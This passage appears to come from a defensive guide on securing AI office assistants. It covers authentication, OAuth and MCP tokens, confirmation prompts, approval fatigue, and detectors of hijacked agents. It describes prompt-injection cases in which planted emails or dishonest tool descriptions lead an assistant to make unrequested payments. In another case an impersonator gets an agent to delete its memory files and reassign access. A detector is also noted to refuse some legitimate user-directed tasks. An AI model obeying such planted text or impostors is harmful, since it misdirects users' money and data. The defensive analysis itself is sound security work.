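Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the user's phone, as well as the password. There is good evidence that it stopped the takeovers, because Meta and the hackers gave similar accounts and had little reason to coordinate them. Meta wrote in its letter that after resetting a password, an attacker could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers said much the same about their own method, and judged that even a code sent by text message would probably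 have been enough to stop them.

The Decoder's early article *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication entirely. A correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) explains that hackers could request password resets for accounts with two-factor authentication but did not get into them. The confusion probably arose because the attack had two stages.

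Meta's count adds nothing to this evidence. The company counted only accounts without two-factor authentication, so protected accounts could not appear in the total.

The second factor worked because the login system required it regardless of what the support assistant had done. It would have been much less useful if the assistant could also have turned it off for users who said they had lost their phones. Any procedure for replacing a second factor therefore has to be about as strict as the factor itself.

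### A copied name in a new chat

The Instagram attackers claimed someone else's account as their own. In *Agents of Chaos*, an attacker posed as the assistant's owner by changing only a display name.

Shapira and colleagues ran this test on Ash, whose owner was called Chris. A researcher who was not the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because it had compared the accounts' user IDs, which do not change when the display name does.

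Next, still using the name "Chris", the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash. The model's input there did not include the earlier conversation, so neither the refusals nor the warning signs carried over. Ash accepted the researcher as the owner because of the name and the tone of the messages. It began preparing to shut down when asked. It also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with, and the researcher changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

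The researcher's user ID was the same in both channels. Ash had checked it in the first, but nothing required Ash to check it in the second. Authentication that depends on the model's judgement can fail in this way, because a check the model makes in one conversation may not happen in the next.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the assistant's instructions, so the model has it in every channel. They call this a partial remedy. The model would still have to compare the sender's ID with the owner's, and in their set-up it could also rewrite its own instruction files, which is how the attacker changed who was in charge. It is safer for the application to compare the IDs and pass the result to the gate. The application could also keep a list of blocked IDs, so that someone who has been caught once stays blocked when they open another chat.

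A permanent ID is valid on only one platform, so an assistant that takes orders through Discord, email and a phone line needs a record of which accounts belong to the same person. Email is the weakest of these channels, because a sender can put any name beside their address and can sometimes forge the address itself. The firm would do better to have people log in to the application than to accept orders by email.

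The ID also identifies an account, not the person using it. If someone stole the manager's Discord account the way attackers stole Instagram accounts, every message they sent from it would have the correct ID. Sensitive changes therefore need fresh proof of identity through a separate device, even when the ID matches.

### Why a matching voice is weak proof

Many voice assistants began with hardly any authentication. Their designers relied on walls and locked doors, and treated anyone within range of the microphone as a legitimate user.

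*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could use a laser to give voice assistants commands silently and from a distance. The small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light much as they respond to sound. The researchers aimed a laser at the microphone and varied its brightness to match the waveform of a spoken command. A beam of 5 milliwatts, about as strong as a laser pointer, could control many smart speakers, and about 60 milliwatts was enough for phones and tablets. The attack worked through closed windows and at up to 110 metres, the longest distance the researchers could safely test.

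Once the device had accepted the command, Sugawara and colleagues could unlock front doors, open garage doors, shop at the owner's expense, and unlock and start some cars connected to the owner's account. Some systems required a PIN but let the attacker keep guessing until one worked. Limiting wrong guesses would have fixed this, but anyone in the room can still overhear a spoken PIN.

*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an attacker could make Amazon's Echo speakers obey commands that the speakers themselves played aloud. Sugawara and colleagues cite earlier work in which malicious smartphone apps played synthetic commands to nearby voice assistants, so an attacker did not need a human voice. These results are about whether a device understands a command, but a device could understand every word and still reject the speaker.

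Speaker verification is meant to establish who is giving the command. The user first records some speech, which the system reduces to a set of measurements. The system then scores each new recording by its similarity to those measurements and accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects the real user more often, for example when they have a cold. The method was designed to distinguish people with different voices, but a voice clone is intended to score well on the same measurements.

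Recent evidence suggests that cloned voices often get past voice authentication. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which synthetic speech fooled the voice authentication of WeChat and Amazon Alexa. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested newer systems. Its researchers trained several openly available voice-cloning systems on Mandarin speakers, which took only a few minutes of speech per person, and tried the cloned voices on commercial verification services. They concluded that verification gives "only partial defense" against modern cloning.

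The same study also tested anti-spoofing detectors, which try to tell synthetic speech from real speech regardless of who is talking. The detectors failed to generalise to kinds of synthesis they had not been trained on. A detector may therefore do well in its maker's tests but badly against a newer voice-cloning program.

People are not a dependable backup. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), listeners have some ability to spot synthetic speech, but their judgements are too inconsistent to establish whether a recording is authentic. Synthetic speech can also pass as a particular person's voice, although this varies with the speaker and the language. If someone who sounds like the manager phones and asks the clerk to approve a payment, the clerk should call back on the manager's known number.

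Unlike a password, the manager's voice is also available to anyone who has heard a recorded talk or a voicemail greeting, and the manager cannot change it after someone has copied it. A voice match is good enough for choosing whose calendar to read out in a private office. For payments, the assistant should require proof from something the manager has, such as an unlocked phone. Requiring this proof also helps against commands hidden in other sound.

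### Lending the assistant limited rights

Knowing who is asking does not restrict an assistant that holds a master key to every system. The usual way to lend it narrower rights is OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without handing over the password. If the manager wants the assistant to read the firm's mail, it works roughly like this:

1. The application sends the manager to the mail provider's own login page.
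2. The manager logs in there and approves certain permissions, such as reading messages but not deleting them.
3. The provider issues a token, a string of characters that stands for those permissions and expires after a set time.
4. The application sends the token with each request for mail, and the provider checks it before answering.

The model does not need to see the token. The application can add it after the gate approves a call, so planted text cannot get the model to repeat the token to a stranger. If the assistant needs to send mail for one task, the manager can approve that permission separately and withdraw it afterwards.

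*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6 percent of organisations use a much cruder method, running their assistants on shared API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. Only 21.9 percent treat an assistant as having its own identity. When several assistants share a key, nobody can tell from the log which of them made a payment or for whom. If the key leaks, cancelling it stops all of them at once, which makes people reluctant to cancel it.

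#### Tokens for tools

An office assistant may use tools from several companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to such tools, and its authorisation rules use a subset of OAuth's features. These rules apply when a tool runs on a server that the assistant reaches over the web. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), a tool that runs as a program on the same computer should not follow them and has to get its credentials another way.

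The same document makes authorisation optional. A tool can therefore comply with the protocol and still answer anyone who connects to it, so the firm has to check whether each of its tools requires a token.

Suppose one of the tools, a currency converter, belongs to a dishonest company. The assistant sends it a token, and the company tries the same token on the firm's payment server. If the payment server checks only that the token is genuine and has not expired, the attempt may work. To address this, the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires the application to name the intended server when it requests a token, and requires each server to check that any token it receives was issued for that server. The payment server would then reject a token meant for the converter. This protection depends on the service that issues the tokens, since not all such services can mark a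 token with its destination.

#### Passing work to another assistant

According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth works well when a person gives rights to one program, but it cannot follow a chain of programs that pass rights on. If the manager asks a general assistant to deal with the invoices, and that assistant passes the payments to a second one, the second assistant needs evidence that the request began with the manager. It should also receive fewer rights than the first. Otsuka and colleagues call this narrowing "scope attenuation" and found no standard in use for verifying it across several steps.

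When one assistant passes a request to another without a record of who made it, the payment server may receive only a valid token from a known assistant. That token doesn't show whether the manager asked for the payment or the first assistant made up the request after reading an email. For a small firm, the simplest solution is to avoid long chains. The application can start the payment assistant itself, with a separate token that comes directly from the manager's login and permits only the payments in the current task.

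Larger organisations cannot always do this, and standards bodies are still working out alternatives. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The project would apply existing standards such as OAuth to assistants and show how to link each assistant's actions to a particular user.

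The paper mostly raises questions, some of them hard. One is how to give an assistant only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Another is what happens when an assistant combines data from several sources, since the result may be more sensitive than any of its parts. For example, a user might be entitled to see each customer's order but not a ranking of the firm's most profitable customers.

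NIST's first effort would cover assistants inside an enterprise but not those from untrusted outside sources. NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an announcement for a November conference talk, still describes the demonstration project as planned. A firm that needs an assistant now will have to build its own design from OAuth, the MCP rules and a gate.

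### An injected command in a genuine session

Suppose the firm has done all this. The manager logs in with a password and a phone code and asks the assistant to deal with the morning's invoices. One email contains a planted instruction to pay 450 euros to the cleaning company, and the model proposes that payment. The application attaches the manager's user ID because this is the manager's session. The gate confirms that the manager may pay invoices of up to 500 euros. The token is genuine, has not expired and is meant for the payment server.

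Each of these checks returns a correct result, but the manager never asked for the payment. Authentication establishes whose session it is, and an injected instruction does not change that. Otsuka and colleagues similarly write that credentials identifying a running program authenticate "the container and not the content". Booth and colleagues also list prompt injection separately from authentication and authorisation, and ask both how to prevent it and how to limit the damage when it happens.

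Authentication does limit the damage, because the planted instruction can use only the rights of the person logged in. It is therefore sensible to read outside mail in a session that cannot change the assistant's rules. To stop the payment itself, the gate also needs provenance labels, which would show that the cleaning company's name came from an email. Booth and colleagues list this kind of tracking among the project's areas of interest.

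Neither defence stops the dishonest clerk, but the firm can make fraud harder by preventing whoever adds a supplier's account from also ordering the first payment to it. The clerk would then need a colleague's help or login.

Step-up authentication can also fail to stop the planted payment. If the payment triggers a request for stronger proof, the request goes to the manager's phone, and the manager may well approve it, having just asked the assistant to pay some invoices. The approval shows that the manager was present and agreed to something, but not that they read the payee's name.

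## Ask for confirmation before consequential actions

A confirmation helps only if the manager can spot the problem from the prompt, and still bothers to look after answering many harmless ones.

### When the gate should ask

A gate should ask the user when its rules cannot settle a question but the user can. If the gate checks invoices against the firm's record of orders, it can allow the paper invoice without asking, because that invoice matches an order. The cleaning company works without written orders. If an email in its name requests 450 euros, the gate cannot tell whether the firm owes the money, but the manager probably can.

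Asking for confirmation would not help with the email about Brandt Paper's new bank account. The manager cannot tell from a screen whether the supplier has changed banks and would only be guessing, so the gate should keep blocking that payment.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, similarly suggest a gate that blocks actions that break the user's restrictions and involves a person when it lacks the evidence to decide.

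The threshold for asking should also depend on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the assistant has read untrusted content. The firm might choose these answers:

| Proposed action | Gate's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Allow | Anyone can delete it |
| Email a customer, before reading outside mail | Allow | No stranger has influenced the text |
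| Email a customer, after reading outside mail | Ask | Nobody can recall the email, and a stranger may have influenced it |
| Pay an invoice that matches an order | Allow | The firm's own record supports the payment |
| Pay a known supplier without a matching order | Ask | The money may be hard to recover, and the amount comes from an email |
| Pay an account that is not on file | Block | The manager cannot judge this from a prompt |

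Aljumaily and colleagues simulated different thresholds on their 0-to-10 severity scale. They assumed how the human reviewer would behave rather than measuring it, so the comparisons between designs are more useful than the exact figures.

Behind the strictest gate, requiring confirmation for every action rated 8 or higher stopped no additional attacks, because the gate had already blocked all the harmful ones. It still produced 0.31 requests per legitimate task. A second design also required confirmation for actions rated 3 or higher once the assistant had read untrusted text. It produced about 0.57 requests per legitimate task and cut the share of episodes in which a hijacked model did something unauthorised from 23.1 to 8.7 percent. The benefit therefore came from asking about fairly minor actions, such as writing a report, when a stranger could have influenced them.

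The researchers could then raise the first threshold from 8 to 10, leaving the second at 3, with almost no effect on harm. This cut confirmation requests from 0.56 to 0.38 per task, but it makes the design more dependent on provenance labels. With a weaker gate and no working labels, the same change raised the share of episodes with a severe action from 1.7 to 7.7 percent.

### What the prompt should contain

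Here is a poor prompt for the payment to the cleaning company:

```
I'm nearly finished with this morning's invoices.
The next step is a routine payment to a known supplier.

[ Continue ]   [ Cancel ]
```

The model wrote this text after reading the email, so the email's author may have influenced it. It also leaves out the payee and the amount. A better prompt would be:

```
Your request:    "Deal with the morning's invoices" (09:02)
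Payment:         450.00 euros to Lindner Cleaning
Account:         ...8820 (the account on file)
Amount from:     an outside email received at 08:41
Matching order:  none
Effect:          pays an outside request that no order supports
Can be undone:   not reliably, once the bank has sent it

[ Do not pay ]   [ Pay 450.00 euros ]
```

Ordinary code fills in every line of the confirmation prompt. It takes the request from the session, the payment from the proposed tool call, the account check from the supplier register, and the source of the amount from its provenance label. If the application also shows any of the email, it should display a short extract as plain text, clearly marked as the sender's words. Otherwise an attacker could write a subject line that looks like part of the confirmation prompt.

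The line about undoing the payment is based on *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. The study suggests that prompts should show whether people can recover from an action. This can differ a lot between actions of the same type. For example, deleting a file that has a backup is easier to recover from than deleting the only copy.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much such details help. In one scenario, the user allows the assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the assistant to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the assistant asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so a confirmation prompt that shows only the last step looks harmless.

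The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked each of them to judge 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe:

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restrictions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
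| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the short description, which is acceptable for a few payments a day but not for hundreds of commands. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Also stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per prompt, the difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, stating the consequence made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 such actions with either of the last two prompts. Real users would probably do worse overall, because they would not expect half of the requests to be unsafe.

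The application should show the confirmation prompt in its own window or on the manager's phone and send the answer directly to the gate, so that forged approvals like those in LivePI have no effect. The approval button should not be on a web page in a browser the assistant controls, because the assistant could click it.

An approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the model changes the amount afterwards, the system has to ask the user again. For shell commands, even running exactly what the user approved may not be enough. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, approved a specific command for saving changes to a software project, but a script in the project ran automatically and added another file to the saved changes. This happened in 9 of 20 runs, without any attacker or any change to the approved command.

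### How people answer

Users of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, accept nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93 percent, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the assistant presented for approval, so they seem to object more often when they are reviewing something larger than a single command.

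Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been less careful because none of their own files were at stake. Some of the decline could also come from hasty testers getting through more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. But even if people refused three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still approve most of them.

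Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of assistants mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the assistant act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effects clear. A prompt to run an installation script, for example, does not show what the script contains.

#### Rules that only postpone the decision

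Letting users set rules in advance can reduce the number of confirmation prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

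People who were asked to confirm every action approved 40 percent of the unrequested ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked fewer unrequested actions overall.

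This comparison is not entirely fair, because people in the second group saw prompts only for categories they had not already allowed or forbidden. Some of the actions were also arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which all 31 people asked in the second group agreed to. Yan's results are still a good reason not to treat "ask" as a safe default. If the office assistant never needs to delete mail, the firm should forbid deletion instead of leaving the decision to a busy manager.

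### Limits on requests

An attacker can also use fatigue deliberately, by having a hijacked assistant ask again and again until someone says yes. Aljumaily and colleagues modelled this with a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action:

`h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k`

Here L is the average number of requests per legitimate task, which represents general fatigue, and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests in the same episode. When L is 0.57, the reviewer catches a harmful action about 75 percent of the time at first, but only about 36 percent after ten earlier requests.

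With this reviewer as the only barrier, a hijacked model carried out a severe action in every episode. When the researchers removed both kinds of fatigue, it still succeeded in 92.6 percent of episodes, because a reviewer who misses one request in ten will eventually miss one if the requests continue.

A cap on requests limits this. After a fixed number in one episode, the gate refuses further requests automatically:

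| Barrier | Requests allowed | Episodes with a severe action | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | No cap | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Reviewer only | 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| Reviewer only | 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| Strictest gate and reviewer | No cap | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Strictest gate and reviewer | 1 | 0.0% | 96.4% |

This model probably overestimates how often reviewers catch harmful actions. Its 75 percent rate is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured with their best prompt, among people who saw an unsafe request half the time. Anthropic's testers did far worse. If reviewers catch only 14 percent of dangerous actions, a cap of one request would still let most attacks through when there is no gate, because the cap limits the attacker's chances without making the reviewer more attentive.

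The firm should therefore apply its fixed rules before any request reaches the manager, and set a low cap on confirmation requests, perhaps two or three per task. When the assistant reaches the cap, the gate should stop the task and show the manager the reason. An attacker could use up the cap to interrupt legitimate work, but an interrupted task does less harm than a wrongly approved payment.

### Classifiers that replace some prompts

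*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial assistants and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could barely inspect or control. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", which uses an automatic reviewer, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

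Auto mode still applies fixed rules first, which let the assistant read files and edit the user's own project without further checks. A second language model, the classifier, checks the remaining actions. It receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the results of earlier calls or the assistant's explanations. Text planted in a web page therefore never reaches the classifier directly, and a hijacked assistant's explanations cannot influence the classifier's decision.

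The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about actions it has flagged. This second step cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. However, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent, based on only 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

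In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It blocked all but 6 of the 143 that the testers refused, so adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share by less than one percentage point. Against attacks that the safety firm Apollo Research designed to get past it, the classifier missed 12 percent at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

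The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09 percent, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

A classifier is probably better than a tired user at judging a long series of shell commands. It is less suitable for the cleaning company's invoice, because it would see only the manager's request to deal with the morning's invoices and a 450-euro payment to a known supplier, and would have little reason to object. The manager might remember that nobody came to clean. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and auto mode returns to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

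### Check that a person clicked

A confirmation also fails if software can click the button. In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security disclosed such a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model operate websites. The extension started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked a button on claude.ai. According to The Hacker News (2026), it never checked whether the browser had marked the click as real or generated by a program.

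Any other extension able to run code on that website could therefore forge the click and start any of nine fixed tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately.

Rejecting any click that the browser marks as generated by a program would fix the flaw, and TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports that this would take one extra line of code. Anthropic had not released a fix by July 14. Turning off "Act without asking" restored the approval step but did not stop the forged clicks.

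The approval button needs the same check. In November, *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a related flaw that let extensions approve prompts in the user's place. Weizman writes in *ThisBash Escape* that Anthropic is retiring the affected feature. For payments, the firm can have the manager unlock a phone and approve there, where an extension on the office computer cannot press the button.

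## Detect an assistant that has been hijacked

A confirmation prompt relies on the manager to notice that something is wrong. In behavioural analysis, software does part of that job by looking for signs that the assistant is no longer carrying out the user's request. Here the user is honest, and the attacker wrote text that the assistant reads.

In the earlier example, an order to pay Lindner Cleaning 450 euros was planted in the paper supplier's email. The gate's task-bound rules stop that payment if the manager asked only for the paper invoice to be paid, but not if the request was to deal with "the morning's invoices". In that second case, without working provenance labels, the firm can detect the hijacking only from the assistant's behaviour.

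### What to record

The log needs the request, everything the assistant read, each tool call with its arguments, and each result:

```
09:02:10  request  manager-1: "Deal with the morning's invoices"
09:02:12  call     read_mail(date="today")
09:02:13  result   3 outside messages, full text saved
09:02:19  call     pay_invoice("Brandt Paper", "...4471", 140.00)
09:02:20  result   paid
09:02:24  call     pay_invoice("Lindner Cleaning", "...8820", 450.00)
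09:02:24  gate     allow
```

Without the saved messages, nobody could tell later whether the second payment came from a real invoice or a planted order.

Saving only tool names, times and sizes keeps the personal data in emails out of the logs, but it makes attacks harder to detect. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors to tell attacked sessions from normal ones and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that had only the tool names, the length of each result and a numeric code for the arguments scored about 0.64. With the text of the arguments and results, they scored at least 0.89. An improvement is to be expected, because a payment to the wrong supplier uses the same tool as a payment to the right one.

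The application, not the model, should write the log and store it where none of the assistant's tools can reach it. In *Agents of Chaos*, an assistant called Ash deleted its own memory files when an impostor asked it to. The firm should also limit who can read the log and decide when to delete old entries.

### Compare each action with the request

One test is whether an action helps with what the user asked for. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, have a language model apply this test to the whole conversation:

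1. It extracts the instructions in the user's message and stores them as the user's goals.
2. It extracts further instructions from the assistant's plans, proposed tool calls and tool results.
3. It scores each of these from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each goal, and adds up the scores.
4. If the total is zero, Task Shield reminds the assistant of the user's goals. If the instruction was a tool call, it also blocks the call.

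If the manager named only the paper supplier, paying Lindner does not contribute to the manager's request, so Task Shield blocks the payment and the assistant carries on with the paper invoice. Looking up Brandt Paper's account would pass, because Task Shield also gives intermediate steps a score.

The vaguer request, a demand for 450 euros, passes because it looks like one of the morning's invoices and so scores above zero. The zero threshold is lenient, since an attacker only has to make the payment look slightly relevant. Adding up the scores makes the test even more lenient for requests with several parts, because each part is another chance to score.

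### Run the step again

Another approach is to change part of the model's input and see whether it still proposes the same action. If an email has taken over the assistant, the user's request should make little difference to what it does next. MELON, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, developed from this observation, works as follows:

1. Before a proposed call runs, MELON runs the model again on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. This asks the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
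2. MELON saves the tool calls from this masked run.
3. It compares the original call with all the saved ones, including those from earlier steps, by how similar they are in meaning.
4. If the similarity exceeds a threshold of 0.8, it stops the task.

Earlier steps matter because the masked run has no other work to do and may reach the attacker's order sooner.

The masked run leaves out the manager's request. If it also produces a payment of 450 euros to Lindner, the email alone was enough to cause the payment, and MELON stops the assistant. But an honest invoice also contains a payment request, so the masked run might produce the payment to Brandt Paper too, and MELON would then stop a payment the manager wanted.

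MELON's known false alarms are similar. All nine that Zhu and colleagues found with GPT-4o came from tasks in which the user told the assistant to follow instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. The researchers argue that these tasks are real security risks, which is fair, but the assistant is still refusing work the user gave it.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, do the reverse, keeping the request and weakening the outside content:

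1. A second model rewrites the outside content so that it still informs but no longer commands. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report.
2. The assistant's model runs again with the user's real request, the same earlier actions and the rewritten content.
3. If this run proposes the same call, the original call goes ahead. If it proposes the same tool with different arguments, a judging model decides whether the original call fits the request.
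4. If the call does not pass, AttriGuard blocks it and gives the assistant a warning in place of a result.

If the manager named only the paper supplier, the rewritten email gives the model little reason to pay Lindner. The model drops that payment in the second run but still proposes the paper payment, because the manager asked for it. AttriGuard should therefore handle honest invoices better than MELON. But if the manager asked for all the morning's invoices to be paid, a plain statement that Lindner is owed 450 euros may be enough for the model to propose the payment again.

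When He and colleagues tried the simpler approach of always giving the assistant the rewritten content, GPT-4.1-mini completed 61.8 percent of honest tasks, compared with 70.6 percent with AttriGuard. Rewriting can lose details that the assistant needs, such as an exact amount.

### Check a plan before committing to it

The order to pay Lindner could also come from a dishonest tool. A currency converter might return an error message that describes the payment as a step needed to fix the error. Such messages are hard to ignore, because an assistant has to react to real errors. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a benchmark of 959 attacks delivered through tools' descriptions, results and error messages.

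Their defence, VIGIL, lets the assistant consider different responses but checks them before anything runs:

1. A model turns the user's request into a rough plan and a set of limits, before any tool can influence it.
2. VIGIL rewrites tool descriptions and results to remove commands and false urgency.
3. The assistant drafts several possible courses of action.
4. A verifying model rejects drafts that break the limits, then those that the request does not require.
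5. The assistant carries out a draft that passed. If none did, it goes back and tries another way.

For the paper invoice, the limits might allow one payment, to Brandt Paper. A draft that also pays Lindner fails, while a draft without the converter can still get the invoice paid. For the morning's invoices, the limits can do little more than require that payments go to suppliers who sent an invoice. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits may not suit open-ended tasks whose goals emerge from what the assistant reads.

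Removing the verifier raised the success rate of tool attacks from 8.1 to 45.1 percent with Qwen3-max. VIGIL did worst against tools that were simply advertised as improved versions of others, which succeeded 24 percent of the time with Qwen3-max and 38 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An assistant that chooses a better-sounding tool breaks no obvious limit, so the firm still needs to review tools before allowing them.

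Lin and colleagues also ran MELON on SIREN. With Qwen3-max, it let through fewer than 1 percent of the attacks in tool results but 88 percent of the direct orders in tool descriptions. A defence that works well against instructions planted in emails may therefore do little against instructions that a dishonest toolmaker puts in a tool's description.

### What the tests found

The first four rows below use AgentDojo and the same kind of attack, in which text poses as an important message from the user. The VIGIL rows use SIREN's tool attacks. Each pair of figures gives the result without the defence, then with it.

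| Defence | Assistant's model | Attacks that succeeded | False alarm rate | Honest tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | Not reported | 69.1% → 73.2% | About 3 times the running time |
| MELON | GPT-4o | 51.0% → 1.0% | 9.3% | 80.4% → 68.0% | About twice the model calls |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% → 0% | Not reported | 57.6% → 67.4% | 2.8 times the running time |
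| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% → 0% | Not reported | 59.8% → 54.4% | 2.9 times the running time |
| VIGIL | Qwen3-max | 73.8% → 8.1% | Not reported | 79.6% → 74.5% | Extra model calls to draft and verify |
| VIGIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9% → 12.0% | Not reported | 65.3% → 40.8% | Extra model calls to draft and verify |

Wang and colleagues measured Task Shield's running time using GPT-4o-mini. Lin and colleagues found that the time VIGIL spent on verification levelled off over 100 tasks, because the system stores and reuses approved courses of action.

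All the defences stop most of these attacks, but the figures somewhat overstate how well they work. The attacks used fixed texts, and attackers who adapt to a detector succeed more often. AttriGuard's attack success rates of zero also exclude 62 of AgentDojo's 944 cases, in which the attack needed only a written reply or the user had let outside content decide what to do. For the office assistant, Task Shield's result on banking tasks, where 6.3 percent of attacks still succeeded, is more relevant than its average.

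Results also vary between research groups. Zhu and colleagues report that an average of 1.3 percent of attacks got past MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, while He and colleagues measured 10.5 percent on the same model and benchmark. The two groups used partly different attacks, and each was promoting its own defence.

False alarms are harder to judge because most of the researchers did not report them. The share of legitimate tasks completed is a poor substitute, because a defence can also change how well the assistant works. Task Shield's feedback may have helped GPT-4o finish tasks it would otherwise have failed, which could hide some false alarms. A firm that wants to know its own rate will have to run the detector on ordinary work and count the false alarms.

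Long tasks are probably affected most, since each tool call is another chance for a false alarm. With AttriGuard, Llama's completion rate on travel tasks fell by roughly 20 percent. Those tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and Llama was unstable enough that its second run often differed from its first for reasons unrelated to an attack.

### Compare the session with normal ones

A firm can also build a profile of what the assistant normally does and look for departures from it. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, do this using only the tool calls and results that pass through a gateway:

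1. They collect the sequences of calls from normal sessions.
2. A program works out which tools depend on others and which can run in any order.
3. It splits the sequences into short, stable units and summarises the conditions under which each makes sense.
4. It checks the order of calls in a new session, and if that looks normal, checks whether the calls make sense together.

Their example is an assistant that directs patients to hospital departments. If it sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, it may use a familiar sequence of tools, but the action fails the check on meaning.

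At the firm, a normal sequence might be an email from a supplier, then a payment to that supplier. A payment to Lindner on a morning when Lindner sent no email would stand out. But if the attacker forged an email from Lindner, the sequence would look normal.

TraceAegis had an F1 score of 0.93 in a healthcare setting and 0.96 in company procurement. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal sessions caught. The benchmark had 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal examples in each setting. Hijackings should be much rarer in an office, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

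The profile also depends on clean examples. In TraceAegis, new sessions can add relationships between tools but never remove any. If a hijacked session gets into the examples, its pattern stays in the profile as normal behaviour. Someone should therefore review the sessions before the program learns from them. They should also rebuild the profile when the assistant gets new tools.

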